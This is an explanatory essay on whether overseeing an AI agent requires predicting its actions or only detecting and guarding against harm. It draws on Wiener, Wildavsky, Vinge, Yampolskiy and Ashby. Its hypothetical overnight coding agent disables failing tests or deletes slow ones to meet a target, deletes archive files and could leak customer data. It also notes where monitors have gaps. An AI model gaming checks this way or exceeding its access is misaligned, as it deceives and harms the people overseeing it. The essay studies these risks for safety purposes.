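# Does overseeing an AI system require predicting its actions, or only detecting and guarding against risks?

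## What an overseer might have to know

Overseeing an AI system means noticing and preventing the harm it might do. The overseer is the person, team or other program responsible for this. An overseer can decide what to allow by estimating in advance how the system will behave (forecast-based oversight), or can watch for signs of danger while the system runs and step in when they appear (risk-based monitoring). Most real arrangements mix the two. People disagree about how much forecasting an overseer can do without, partly because the word "prediction" covers several quite different kinds of knowledge.

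In an invented but ordinary case, a software company's automated tests take forty minutes to run, and at seven in the evening an engineer asks an AI agent to get them under ten. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking many actions, such as running code or sending messages.) The agent can edit the code, run commands and write to the company's shared storage. The engineer, who is its overseer, goes home and comes back at eight in the morning. By then she needs to know what the agent changed, whether the tests still check what they used to check, whether anything left the company's network, and whether she can undo anything she dislikes. It is harder to say what she needed to know when she assigned the task.

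### Five things "prediction" can mean

She might want to know the agent's steps, such as that it will delete a certain folder of old test data at 2:14. This is *action prediction*, knowing in advance which particular step a system will take. The agent may take thousands of steps overnight, each depending on the result of the one before, so anyone who could list them all at seven would have little need for the agent.

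A *rate forecast*, which is more modest, estimates how often a kind of behaviour will occur over many uses. Suppose that in 8 of 400 earlier jobs, or 2%, the agent switched off a failing test instead of repairing the fault. Over twenty nights the engineer should expect 0.4 such incidents, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The company can use that estimate to decide how much checking to pay for. But the forecast gives the engineer almost no information about tonight in particular, assumes that tonight's job resembles the other 400, and covers only behaviour that somebody thought to count.

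She may also have good reason to expect the tests to run in under ten minutes by morning, without knowing how. This is *outcome prediction*, which means knowing what result a system will tend to bring about without knowing its steps. She could be right and still be unhappy, because the system could reduce the time by deleting the slow tests.

*Consequence prediction* means predicting what would happen if the agent took a given action. For example, an overseer can know that if the agent deletes the folder of test data, the data will be lost for good because nobody kept a copy. She can know this without having an opinion on whether the agent will delete it.

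An overseer might also know a *bound*, a limit on what a system can do or reach, whatever it chooses. If an agent has no password for the customer database, the overseer can predict that it won't alter a customer's record. The evidence for that prediction is the agent's lack of access rather than its habits. The overseer does have to be right about the passwords, because one old credential forgotten in a configuration file would be enough to let the agent in.

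So when someone claims that overseers must be able to predict an AI system, or that they don't need to, it helps to ask which of these they mean. An engineer who can't predict the system's actions at all may still be well informed on the other four.

The alternatives to prediction also need careful definitions. To *detect* is to notice harmful behaviour, or signs of it, once it has begun. A *guard* is a measure that blocks, limits or reverses harm without the overseer needing to know the cause in advance. Nightly backups are a guard because they restore the test data whether the agent deleted it, a colleague did, or a disk failed. The missing password is also a guard, and it enforces a bound, whereas backups only make some mistakes easier to undo. A *contingency plan* is a response prepared before an emergency, to be carried out when stated conditions are met. For example, the company might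 write down that if the agent's machine sends more than a gigabyte out of the network in an hour, the engineer on call revokes the agent's passwords, disconnects the machine and phones the head of security. Such a plan doesn't require an estimate of how likely the emergency is, but it does require a reliable trigger and people who can be reached at any hour.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

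The debate over how much an overseer must know before a machine starts running is older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out one side of it in *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene in its operation. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics those people had not foreseen.

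Wiener conceded that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But a machine works faster than its operators think, so they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished the task, when criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. An operator who can switch the machine off also needs to know when to do it. Wiener pointed to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they receive no information about where their limbs are.

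He concluded from this that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He worried, for example, about a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

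Wiener demanded knowledge of a machine's purpose, which is close to outcome prediction, when nobody can interfere in time. He did not ask for action prediction, having just explained why nobody would achieve it. His argument gives overseers who can interfere in time much less reason to know the machine's purpose, though he did not say they could ignore it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener was arguing from, replied in the same journal that September. In an extract printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

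It seems to me-free reading of the two that they mostly talk past each other.

Samuel's claim is about where a machine's intentions come from, and Wiener's is about when people get to understand them, so both can be true of one program. Samuel reported that his program learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours, starting from a list of parameters whose correct signs and weights were unknown. Everything it did followed from rules he wrote, but he still could not have predicted its next move. Samuel's reply also doesn't address Wiener's plainest example, a bottle factory that someone programs for maximum productivity and that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles. The factory has no will of its own and causes this harm by doing what its owner asked for.

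Samuel's view had not softened by 1981, when his draft comments on Wiener's work called the later Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). Twenty-one years without the catastrophe count against Wiener's sense of urgency, but they are weaker evidence against his argument. That argument concerned machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anybody to step in, and it has little bearing on machines that people could switch off at leisure.

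### A condition on time

The bottle factory has another use. Nothing about it is fast: the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. What ruins him is that the news travels more slowly than the damage, so speed matters only by comparison, and Wiener's point becomes a condition that an overseer can check:

detection delay + response time < time to irreversible harm

Detection delay is the time from the start of harmful behaviour until the overseer notices it. Response time is the time from then until somebody has stopped the behaviour and repaired the damage. The right-hand side is the time from the start of the behaviour until the first damage becomes permanent.

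The overnight agent mistakes an archive for scratch space at 2:00 and starts deleting files. The storage system keeps deleted files for 60 minutes and then wipes them. A monitoring program scans the log every 15 minutes and pages an on-call engineer, who needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in, stop the agent and restore the files. In the worst case, recovery takes 15 + 30 = 45 minutes, which is less than 60, so the company loses nothing. With hourly scans, the worst case is 60 + 30 = 90 minutes. By 3:30, when the engineer is ready to restore the files, the system has wiped everything the agent deleted before 2:30.

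The company could scan more often, or it could leave the scans alone and keep deleted files for a day, which is 1,440 minutes. If it keeps the files, nobody needs to wake up. The overseer finds the damage at 8:00 and spends 30 minutes on it, using 390 of the 1,440 minutes. Keeping the files gives the overseer enough time and doesn't require anybody to learn anything about the agent.

For some actions no such margin exists. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the harm is permanent within seconds, and even the best monitor would detect it too late. Wiener's demand applies in full here, and the overseer needs to be sure beforehand that the agent won't send the email. The alternative is a bound, such as giving the agent's machine no route to outside email.

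The condition still requires the overseer to predict something. The right-hand side is a consequence prediction, and an engineer who doesn't know about the 60-minute wipe cannot tell whether 45 minutes is quick enough. The left-hand side has a worse problem, because a monitor that looks for deletions will not react if the agent corrupts the files and leaves them in place, and then the detection delay has no upper limit. Such *unforeseen behaviour*, meaning behaviour of a kind the overseer had not listed, makes detection difficult as well as prediction.

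### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the dispute in general terms in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), with drugs and public hazards in mind. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, he defined anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, such as an industry's ability to quickly invent drugs for new diseases. Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, found the same split in the management of large projects, between a control-oriented school that aims to predict risks and a flexible one whose parties manage them jointly.

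Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, mainly because people can imagine a great many dangers but cannot tell in advance which are real. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, his book also argues that each wrong guess uses up resources that would have helped against the danger that did arrive. He thought anticipation was better only under strict conditions, which he listed as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". For the overnight agent, meeting those conditions comes very close to predicting its actions.

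Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience alone, however. In an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) (Sanford Weiner, not the mathematician) argued that when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover, but can keep reacting to those they can overcome. Wiener, whose worries were quite different, set nearly the same condition, requiring foresight where the harm cannot be undone.

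Wildavsky held that resilience also has a prerequisite, because organisations rarely develop it without experience of coping with adversity. For example, a company that has never restored a file from its backups can't be sure they work.

In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum questions how far the preference for resilience carries over to AI. He argues that if a threat is completely unknown, planning for resilience is as impossible as analysing the risk. Such total ignorance is rare: the Venetians of the Black Death knew that something was spreading disease, though not that it was a bacterium. But he considers superintelligent AI less well suited to the resilience approach than the plague was. His objection is strongest for systems much more powerful than the people overseeing them, and much weaker for an agent that might, for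 example, delete the wrong folder.

An overseer can combine the strategies by using them in order. Kudesia (2018) describes organisations that first gather information to turn uncertainty into risks with known probabilities, then rely on resilience for the uncertainty that remains. For the engineer, that would mean studying the 400 earlier jobs and still keeping the backups. Bounds are hard to place in this sequence because somebody has to set them in advance, as with anticipation, yet they protect against dangers that nobody thought of.

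### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. *Control* consists of operational measures, taken before or during the system's work, that aim to prevent failures. The engineer exercises control when she withholds a password. *Oversight* takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives against future ones. The engineer exercises oversight when she reads the agent's changes at eight. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for the two together. An overseer in the everyday sense usually does both.

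An automatic alert that wakes an engineer counts as oversight in this scheme, but it prevents nothing until she uses some control, such as revoking a password. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs control as well. All oversight also depends on the ability to detect failures, which requires understanding the system well enough to recognise them.

Manheim and Homewood think that live review of an AI system's code changes achieves little, so having somebody stay up to watch may not solve the overnight case. People can test changes to complex software, and can sometimes prove properties of them, but live review is not meaningful when even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. An engineer who reads every line at 2:14 may see the edit immediately and still not detect the fault in it for several weeks.

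Control requires either limits set in advance or immediate human judgement about what to allow. Limits can have gaps, or an adversary may get around them. Research on AI control, a branch of AI safety, assumes that the system may be uncooperative rather than forecasting whether it is.

Wherever somebody is responsible for a machine that acts on its own, then, there are three things to ask:

1. What did the overseer have to predict?
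2. What did the overseer have to detect?
3. What happened to behaviour nobody had foreseen?

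## A chess program whose moves cannot be predicted

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides). The people who built Deep Blue could not predict which moves it would play. If one of them could have done so unaided, that person could have played just as well against Kasparov.

This is *Vinge's principle*: in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less able player can't predict every move of a more able one. Vernor Vinge was a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human being with amplified intelligence. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints, he recalls that the editor John Campbell turned him down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, much of it about AI alignment, the problem of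 building AI systems whose goals match what people want.)

The principle rules out predicting *every* move, but a weaker player can still predict many of them. A club player will guess right whenever Deep Blue has only one sensible way to recapture a piece. His wrong guesses will mostly be on the moves that make Deep Blue stronger than he is.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares neural networks by their Elo rating and by how often they choose the same move as Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points. A network that matched Stockfish 22% of the time had a rating of 1075, one that matched it 37% of the time had 1467, and Stockfish had 2689. The relation is loose, since another network matched Stockfish 29% of the time but had a rating of only 1078.

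Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the same idea much further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a network on 15.3 billion of Stockfish's estimates of how good a move is, then had it play whichever move it scored highest, without looking ahead. Its rating against people at fast chess on the website Lichess was 2895, grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2711. So a good predictor of a strong player is itself a strong player, though in this case the remaining errors left it 412 points below Stockfish.

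### The same odds and the opposite result

A novice playing Deep Blue doesn't know what moves it will make but is nearly certain that he will lose. Arbital calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program gets more capable, people get worse at predicting its exact actions and better at predicting their outcome.

A thought experiment on Arbital shows that the novice can be sure of a game's result without knowing anything about the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, he writes down odds for every legal move. His odds can be well calibrated even if he knows nothing, because with 20 legal moves he can give each one 5%, and over many turns the moves he gave 5% will be played 5% of the time. If he knows a little chess, he can do better by giving sensible-looking moves higher odds. Now he plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using exactly the odds he would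 have given for Deep Blue. In any position, his forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet he expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose the novice gives a 5% chance that Deep Blue's next move will look like a blunder, and that he is well calibrated, so Deep Blue plays such a move one time in 20. It does so when its search has found something he missed, such as a queen sacrifice that wins nine moves later. RandomBlue also plays such a move one time in 20, but it does so whether or not the move is good, and usually the move is a blunder. The chance that RandomBlue plays no such move in 40 moves is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

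The novice should therefore draw different conclusions from a surprising move depending on which program played it. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after *z* than after any other legal move. If *z* looked terrible to the novice, he has probably underrated it, and his position is worse than he thought. If RandomBlue plays *z*, he learns only the result of a random draw.

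If the novice could trace every continuation of the game, he could work out who was going to win from his odds for the moves. No one can do that, so his belief about the result comes instead from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

An overseer can therefore face two very different kinds of unpredictable system. A system like RandomBlue makes mistakes that favor no particular outcome, and forecasting how often they occur covers them fairly well. When a system like Deep Blue does something surprising, the action serves its objective, so if that objective is wrong, each surprise is more likely to make things worse.

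### When the principle holds

Vinge's principle applies only in rich domains. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no player can be superhuman at it or surprise them with a better move. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts a problem as rich if extra computing power keeps leading to improvements on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich by this definition, and neither is a problem with one excellent solution among a great many equally bad ones. The bad solutions give no hint of where to find the excellent one, so a very capable system may do no better than a person.

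There also has to be a real gap in ability, and the match of 1997 is a weaker example of this than people tend to assume. Kasparov took 2.5 points out of 6. Deep Blue's 58% score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, so he had no good reason to expect to lose any particular game. A novice did. The gap between engines can be larger than the one Kasparov faced: *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for its rival Leela Chess Zero in April 2026, and 208 points would mean a score of about 77% for Stockfish. (These ratings come from games between engines, so they can't be set beside a human player's.)

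One objection is that Deep Blue's moves were predictable all along, because it was only a program and somebody with the code and enough paper could calculate its moves by hand.

This is true in principle, but if a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, an analyst who needs one minute for each position would take about 34,000 years to find the move. Vinge's principle is best read as a claim about what someone can predict in the time available. This makes it similar to Wiener's complaint that people understand what a machine has done only after it has finished.

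Running a second copy of the program would be much quicker than working through it on paper. If the program contains nothing random, the copy produces the same move from the same position. This is consistent with the principle, since a person with a copy of Deep Blue can also play as well as Deep Blue. Overseers can likewise run a copy of an agent in a harmless setting and see what it does, but it is hard to give the copy the same inputs. A chess position is small and easy to copy, whereas an agent at work reads files, web pages and messages that may not exist yet when the test takes place.

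Slow reconstruction is also useful after the event, because an analyst with a log and a week to study it can often find out why a program played as it did and repair the fault. Whether the repair comes soon enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent.

### The prediction problem

We can be nearly certain who will win a chess game only if we are certain what the program is playing for. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was playing to win because they had built it to do so. In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody knows what advanced AI systems are aiming for. They conclude that prediction is the most fundamental problem in AI safety, and their essay probably makes the best case yet for oversight based on forecasts.

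For Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calling a system safe means saying that its outcomes will fall within some target set. They don't specify the set, which might contain every outcome in which humanity survives, only those in which everyone lives in a permanent utopia, or those in which the system never lies to its operators. Whichever set people choose, they first have to predict whether running the system will lead to an outcome in it, or at least make one more likely. A method for doing this is a *prediction algorithm*, and the *prediction problem* is the problem of creating such methods for future AI systems. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this problem more basic than alignment, because finding out whether a system shares our values means finding out what it will work towards.

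The obvious reply is that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as long as they know the move will bring it closer to winning. Similarly, it might be enough to know that an AI system's goals match ours. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, which they say would defeat the system's purpose. But they think the appeal to goals assumes what it is supposed to provide, and they examine three things that a system's *utility function*, the ranking of outcomes that its behaviour serves, could be.

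A statement about what a system wants could be a summary of what it does. For example, rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this reading, "the system doesn't want to hurt people" just means it doesn't tend to hurt people, which is what the overseer was trying to find out.

The system's goal could be something it learned in training. In one example, a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth, and its trainers assume that it has learned to solve labyrinths. When they release it, it comes across some red paint and paints all the ground it can reach, because it had learned to prefer red ground. Both goals produce the same behaviour in the labyrinth, so the trainers cannot tell from the robot's success there which one it has. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and it has no agreed solution.

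Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that if engineers built a utility function into a system, knowing it would solve the prediction problem, but they call such functions a technological fantasy for general AI. Developers produce the most promising systems by minimising an error function, and knowing that function is little help in predicting what the system will do.

The charge of circularity against the first reading is somewhat hasty. Past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour, and a novice who had never seen Deep Blue's code could learn from its record to expect it to win. The evidence is weak when future circumstances differ from those on record, but that is an ordinary sampling problem. The second reading is more worrying, because the labyrinth shows how a perfect record can mislead.

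The third reading shows that chess is far from the usual case. Deep Blue had a built-in objective, so its overseers could predict the outcome with almost no effort. If somebody had accidentally trained a chess network to prolong games rather than win them, its moves would be just as hard to predict, and the novice's confident forecast would be wrong.

Chess is also unusual in that winning is the only outcome anybody cares about, because a won game has no harmful side effects. The engineer's target set includes many requirements she didn't mention when she assigned the job, such as keeping the slow tests.

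### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to argue that the prediction problem may have no solution, even for a single system that somebody has studied closely. (They don't rely on the better-known theorem that no procedure can judge the safety of every possible program.) They use "deliberation" to mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons, and argue as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
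2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that changes how likely it is to act outside the target set.
3. So no such algorithm can exist.

They don't claim to prove the first premise. The intuition is that people have to go through the reasons to learn where they lead, and that any earlier guess may turn out to be incomplete. This is compatible with determinism. An outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether she will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the prediction would take far more computation than the choice itself, so it gives her no shortcut. They think the premise applies beyond human minds, because it seems to follow from how reasoning works in general.

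The second premise depends on three further claims: a prediction algorithm would cover the agent's deliberation about harmful acts, a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any computation sufficiently simpler than itself, and a safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the system it applies to.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss how the argument could fail at each of these points. The last claim fails if the algorithm can be more complex than the agent, but the algorithm must then be unintelligent, because an intelligent one would need a predictor of its own. They consider such a "stupid but complex" predictor pure speculation.

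The middle claim fails if the agent can't run the algorithm or doesn't know its own source code. They dismiss this exception as ad hoc because they have no idea how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one fairly simple thing. The exception deserves more credit, because the contradiction arises only if the agent has both the algorithm and a description of itself to run it on. An overseer who keeps both on a machine the agent can't reach avoids the contradiction without making the agent less able to learn, but she then depends on the agent never gaining access to that machine.

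The remaining claim concerns certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an overseer may not need to be certain that a system will do no harm, and that a high probability may be enough. The first premise would then have to be that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions with high probability. They find this implausible, since people make such predictions all the time. Someone can be fairly confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner, for example, without thinking about it. So the argument counts against provably safe AI but not against probabilistic prediction.

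They still have two worries about probabilities. Because so much is at stake, they want any prediction to have a provable margin of error, but they know of no method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They also cite the good regulator theorem, according to which a controller must contain a model of what it controls.

A safety-prediction algorithm has to determine only whether the result will fall outside the target set, not what the result will be. Before a chess program begins its search, no line in it could specify which move it will play, but a line could correctly specify that the move will be legal, because the program considers only legal moves. So the first premise is plausible for the complete result of a deliberation but false for some features of that result.

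Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that harm differs from illegality in chess, because a general agent can weigh reasons for and against a harmful act, and whether it does harm depends on that weighing. That seems right for any harm the agent is able to do, but it doesn't apply to harm the agent has no means of doing. If the harm requires a password that the agent lacks and cannot get, the agent can't do it, whatever it decides.

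The essay therefore shifts between two kinds of prediction. It argues that overseers need to predict outcomes, which is reasonable, but its case that prediction is impossible relies largely on the difficulty of predicting actions, which it has already said nobody needs to do. It still makes a good argument against anyone who certifies a highly intelligent system as safe because they have worked out what it will decide.

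If the prediction problem has no solution, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want AI safety researchers to work on minimising the risk that anyone achieves artificial general intelligence, which would mean distinguishing dangerous from benign research and suppressing the dangerous kind. They add that their argument shouldn't discourage any safety research yet. They also decline to give a probability of catastrophe because, they say, the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us lies behind "an epistemic event horizon". This is hard to reconcile with their concession, which does not rule out probabilistic prediction.

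### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already offered a much shorter argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He calls an AI system unpredictable if people who know its final goals still can't reliably work out the exact steps it will take to pursue them. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

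This result is Vinge's principle with "superintelligence" in place of "Deep Blue", and the same qualifications apply. It rules out predicting all of the system's decisions, but not most of them, and it doesn't cover a person who uses a copy of the system to predict them. It also treats intelligence as a single quantity, the ability to make the right decisions. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) marks the result as proven but not rigorously, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it.

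*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* calls the earlier arguments brief and rather informal, and tries to reconstruct this one. It argues that acting well in a complicated environment requires a good model of it, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. Predicting that agent requires capturing its model, which an observer with a worse model can't do. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that the observer could make up for this with speed or a simpler method: training also pushes the more intelligent agent towards speed and simplicity, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

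This version has the advantage that it treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. But a model that is worse overall can still be better on the part that matters. The engineer's agent may understand her code far better than she does, while she knows more about which machines the agent can connect to, and for some questions that is all she needs to know. The essay distinguishes predicting an agent's actions from predicting its goals, and suggests giving up on predicting actions. It argues that predicting goals also gets harder as agents improve, and that overseers will need to do it more precisely because a more capable agent exploits small errors in its goal more thoroughly. It says good approximations may still be possible.

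Yampolskiy also acknowledges that his proof leaves better-than-random statistical prediction possible, and he cites people who expect to know much more than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the values of a superintelligence's creators would shape its world, so people could predict a lot about the outcome from a fairly small number of plausible values. He added that economic rationality would make competing superintelligences predictable in some respects. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested bounding the possibilities by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Both were answering Vinge's earlier claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable, but their points also apply here.

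Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, though people can still strive for safer AI. The impossibility doesn't follow from the proof, because a system whose every available action was harmless would be perfectly safe, however surprising its choices. He needs the further premise that some harmful actions are always available, which is likely for a capable system with access to the outside world. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues more broadly that controlling AI requires solving several problems already known to be unsolvable. He supports this with results quoted from many fields and admits that the quotations are in a way cherry-picked. But these results don't show that an overseer must solve those problems in general. She has to deal only with the system in front of her, and a problem that nobody can solve in general may be easy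 in a particular case.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) reach a related conclusion about present-day language models in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. They ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a request that it should handle safely. They represent the model as a learner that picks out a safe answer word by word from a known set. Under a standard assumption about computationally hard problems, they show that computing or even approximating the relevant limit on its mistakes takes an impractical amount of time. They argue that nobody can therefore efficiently predict that an answer will be safe before the model has generated it and somebody has inspected it. They see this as partly good, because an attacker who wants a particular unsafe answer faces the same difficulty. The theorem covers the worst case, and real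 models may be easier to predict. Even if they are not, the result does not rule out oversight by someone who reads each finished answer before it is released.

### Options nobody imagined

An overseer who guards against dangers instead of predicting actions still has to know what the dangers are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A list of what might go wrong with such an agent will have gaps, and a monitor built from that list will have the same gaps.

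The classic reason people can't predict an agent's actions is that it is more intelligent than they are, but Yudkowsky points out that this isn't the only reason. A program may search possibilities that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are overall. Prediction can therefore fail well before superintelligence, with an agent that is worse than the engineer at most of her job.

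There is also a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century man who wants a cooler house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but he wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. An overseer in his position gains little from reading the agent's plans before approving them. Arbital adds that the overseer may also be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the agent could do.

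This is a serious problem for risk-based monitoring, and it largely undermines the hope that detection is easy where prediction is hard. But the novice at the chessboard can rule out some risks without imagining everything the program might do in the game. He knows that it won't upset the board, because it can't move physical objects. During the match with Kasparov, a member of the IBM team sat at the board and moved the pieces. The novice knows a limit on what the program can do, and that limit holds even for moves nobody has thought of.

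Prospect's *The next move* quotes Kasparov as saying, "When I see something that is beyond my understanding, I'm afraid." It also considers what the machines' next move would be, and concludes that they wouldn't make one. This was correct for Deep Blue. Nobody had to predict its moves to be safe from it, because the most anyone could lose was a chess match. IBM had built it to produce unforeseen behaviour, which turned up in every game, and the person at the board had little to detect beyond an illegal move or a crash.

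How reassuring this is in other cases depends on how well people know the machine and its surroundings. Yudkowsky notes that even a tic-tac-toe program is containable only if it can't, for example, use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The limits of the hardware prevent this, rather than the rules of tic-tac-toe, so people have to be right about the hardware to know that the program is contained.

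Some limits on what an agent can do are very secure. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that chemistry is understood well enough for people to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The opposing argument is that people in the 10th century could not have set limits on what the 20th would be able to do. An overseer's confidence in a limit should depend on which of these cases her own resembles. A chess computer with no network connection is close to the chemistry case. Limits on an agent that can run commands on a networked machine are less certain, because they depend on software in which people keep finding new faults. They are less certain still if the agent can also talk to people, since Arbital counts human psychology among the domains whose rules we don't fully know.

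An overseer can also know something about an agent's methods without knowing its plan. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and recognise pipes and superconducting cables in it without knowing what the machine is for. Efficient ways to gather and move energy are useful for almost any purpose, and so are money, computing power and access to other systems. If that argument is right, a monitor can watch for an agent acquiring these things without the overseer having to imagine what the agent would do with them. Such a monitor misses an agent that can do damage with what it already has, such as permission to delete a folder.

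## A thermostat and what a regulator must know

A thermostat keeps a laboratory water bath between 36 and 37°C without any forecast of what will cool it. Someone may lower in a cold flask, top up the water or leave a door open, and nobody can list every such event in advance.

The example comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby was an English psychiatrist who wanted a theory of regulation general enough for animals, machines and economies. In his terms, a regulator keeps certain *essential variables* (here, the water's temperature) within acceptable limits despite *disturbances* (the flask, the open door). He assumes that someone has already chosen the essential variables and their limits. An overseer fits this scheme if we treat things like the contents of the customer database as her essential variables and count the agent's actions among the disturbances.

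### Acting on the cause or on the error

A mouse that runs for its hole when it sees the cat is using *cause-controlled* regulation, because it acts on the cause of harm before the harm arrives. A thermostat is *error-controlled*, because it gets no information about the flask until the water has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a cow that uses both methods. Its error-controlled reflex starts only after its blood has cooled, when a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin register the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first, which leaves the error-controlled reflex as only a reserve.

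Error control can never be perfect because, as Ashby explains, the regulator gets its information about disturbances only from the errors they cause. A thermostat detects flasks and draughts only through the changes they make in the temperature. The better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets about them, and if the temperature never moved, it would have nothing to act on. If the heater switches on at 36.3°C, for example, the water has to cool to 36.3°C before anything happens, and it cools a little more while the element warms up.

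A water bath can tolerate this, because the small errors supply the information that prevents large ones. But this only works if there are stages between a slight error and ruin. Ashby's example is a land animal, which passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst and can still recover partway through. An email that sends the customer list to a stranger has no intermediate stage, so error control can't prevent the leak.

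A thermostat is imperfect, but it can handle causes that nobody listed, because it responds to any fall in temperature. A cause-controlled bath might have a camera that recognises approaching flasks and starts the heater early. In principle it could hold the temperature exactly, but only until somebody dropped in a handful of ice, which the camera isn't set up to recognise. A thermostat would still turn on the heater once the ice cooled the water.

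A thermostat can correct only problems that affect the temperature and that heat can fix. If algae grow in the bath, the thermometer doesn't detect them. If the heating element burns out, the thermometer registers the fall in temperature, but the thermostat can only switch on a heater that no longer works. The designer also had to predict that switching on the heater would warm the water, which is a consequence prediction. A thermostat wired the wrong way round would heat water that was already too hot.

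Ashby also describes a defence that needs no information while it works. A tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing. His opposite example is a fencer without armour, who has to watch his opponent closely and parry each thrust. Withholding the database password from an AI system protects the customer records the way the shell protects the tortoise.

### Twelve disturbances and three responses

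A regulator that works by responding needs enough different responses. Ashby uses a game to work out how many. The disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. His result, the *law of requisite variety*, assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

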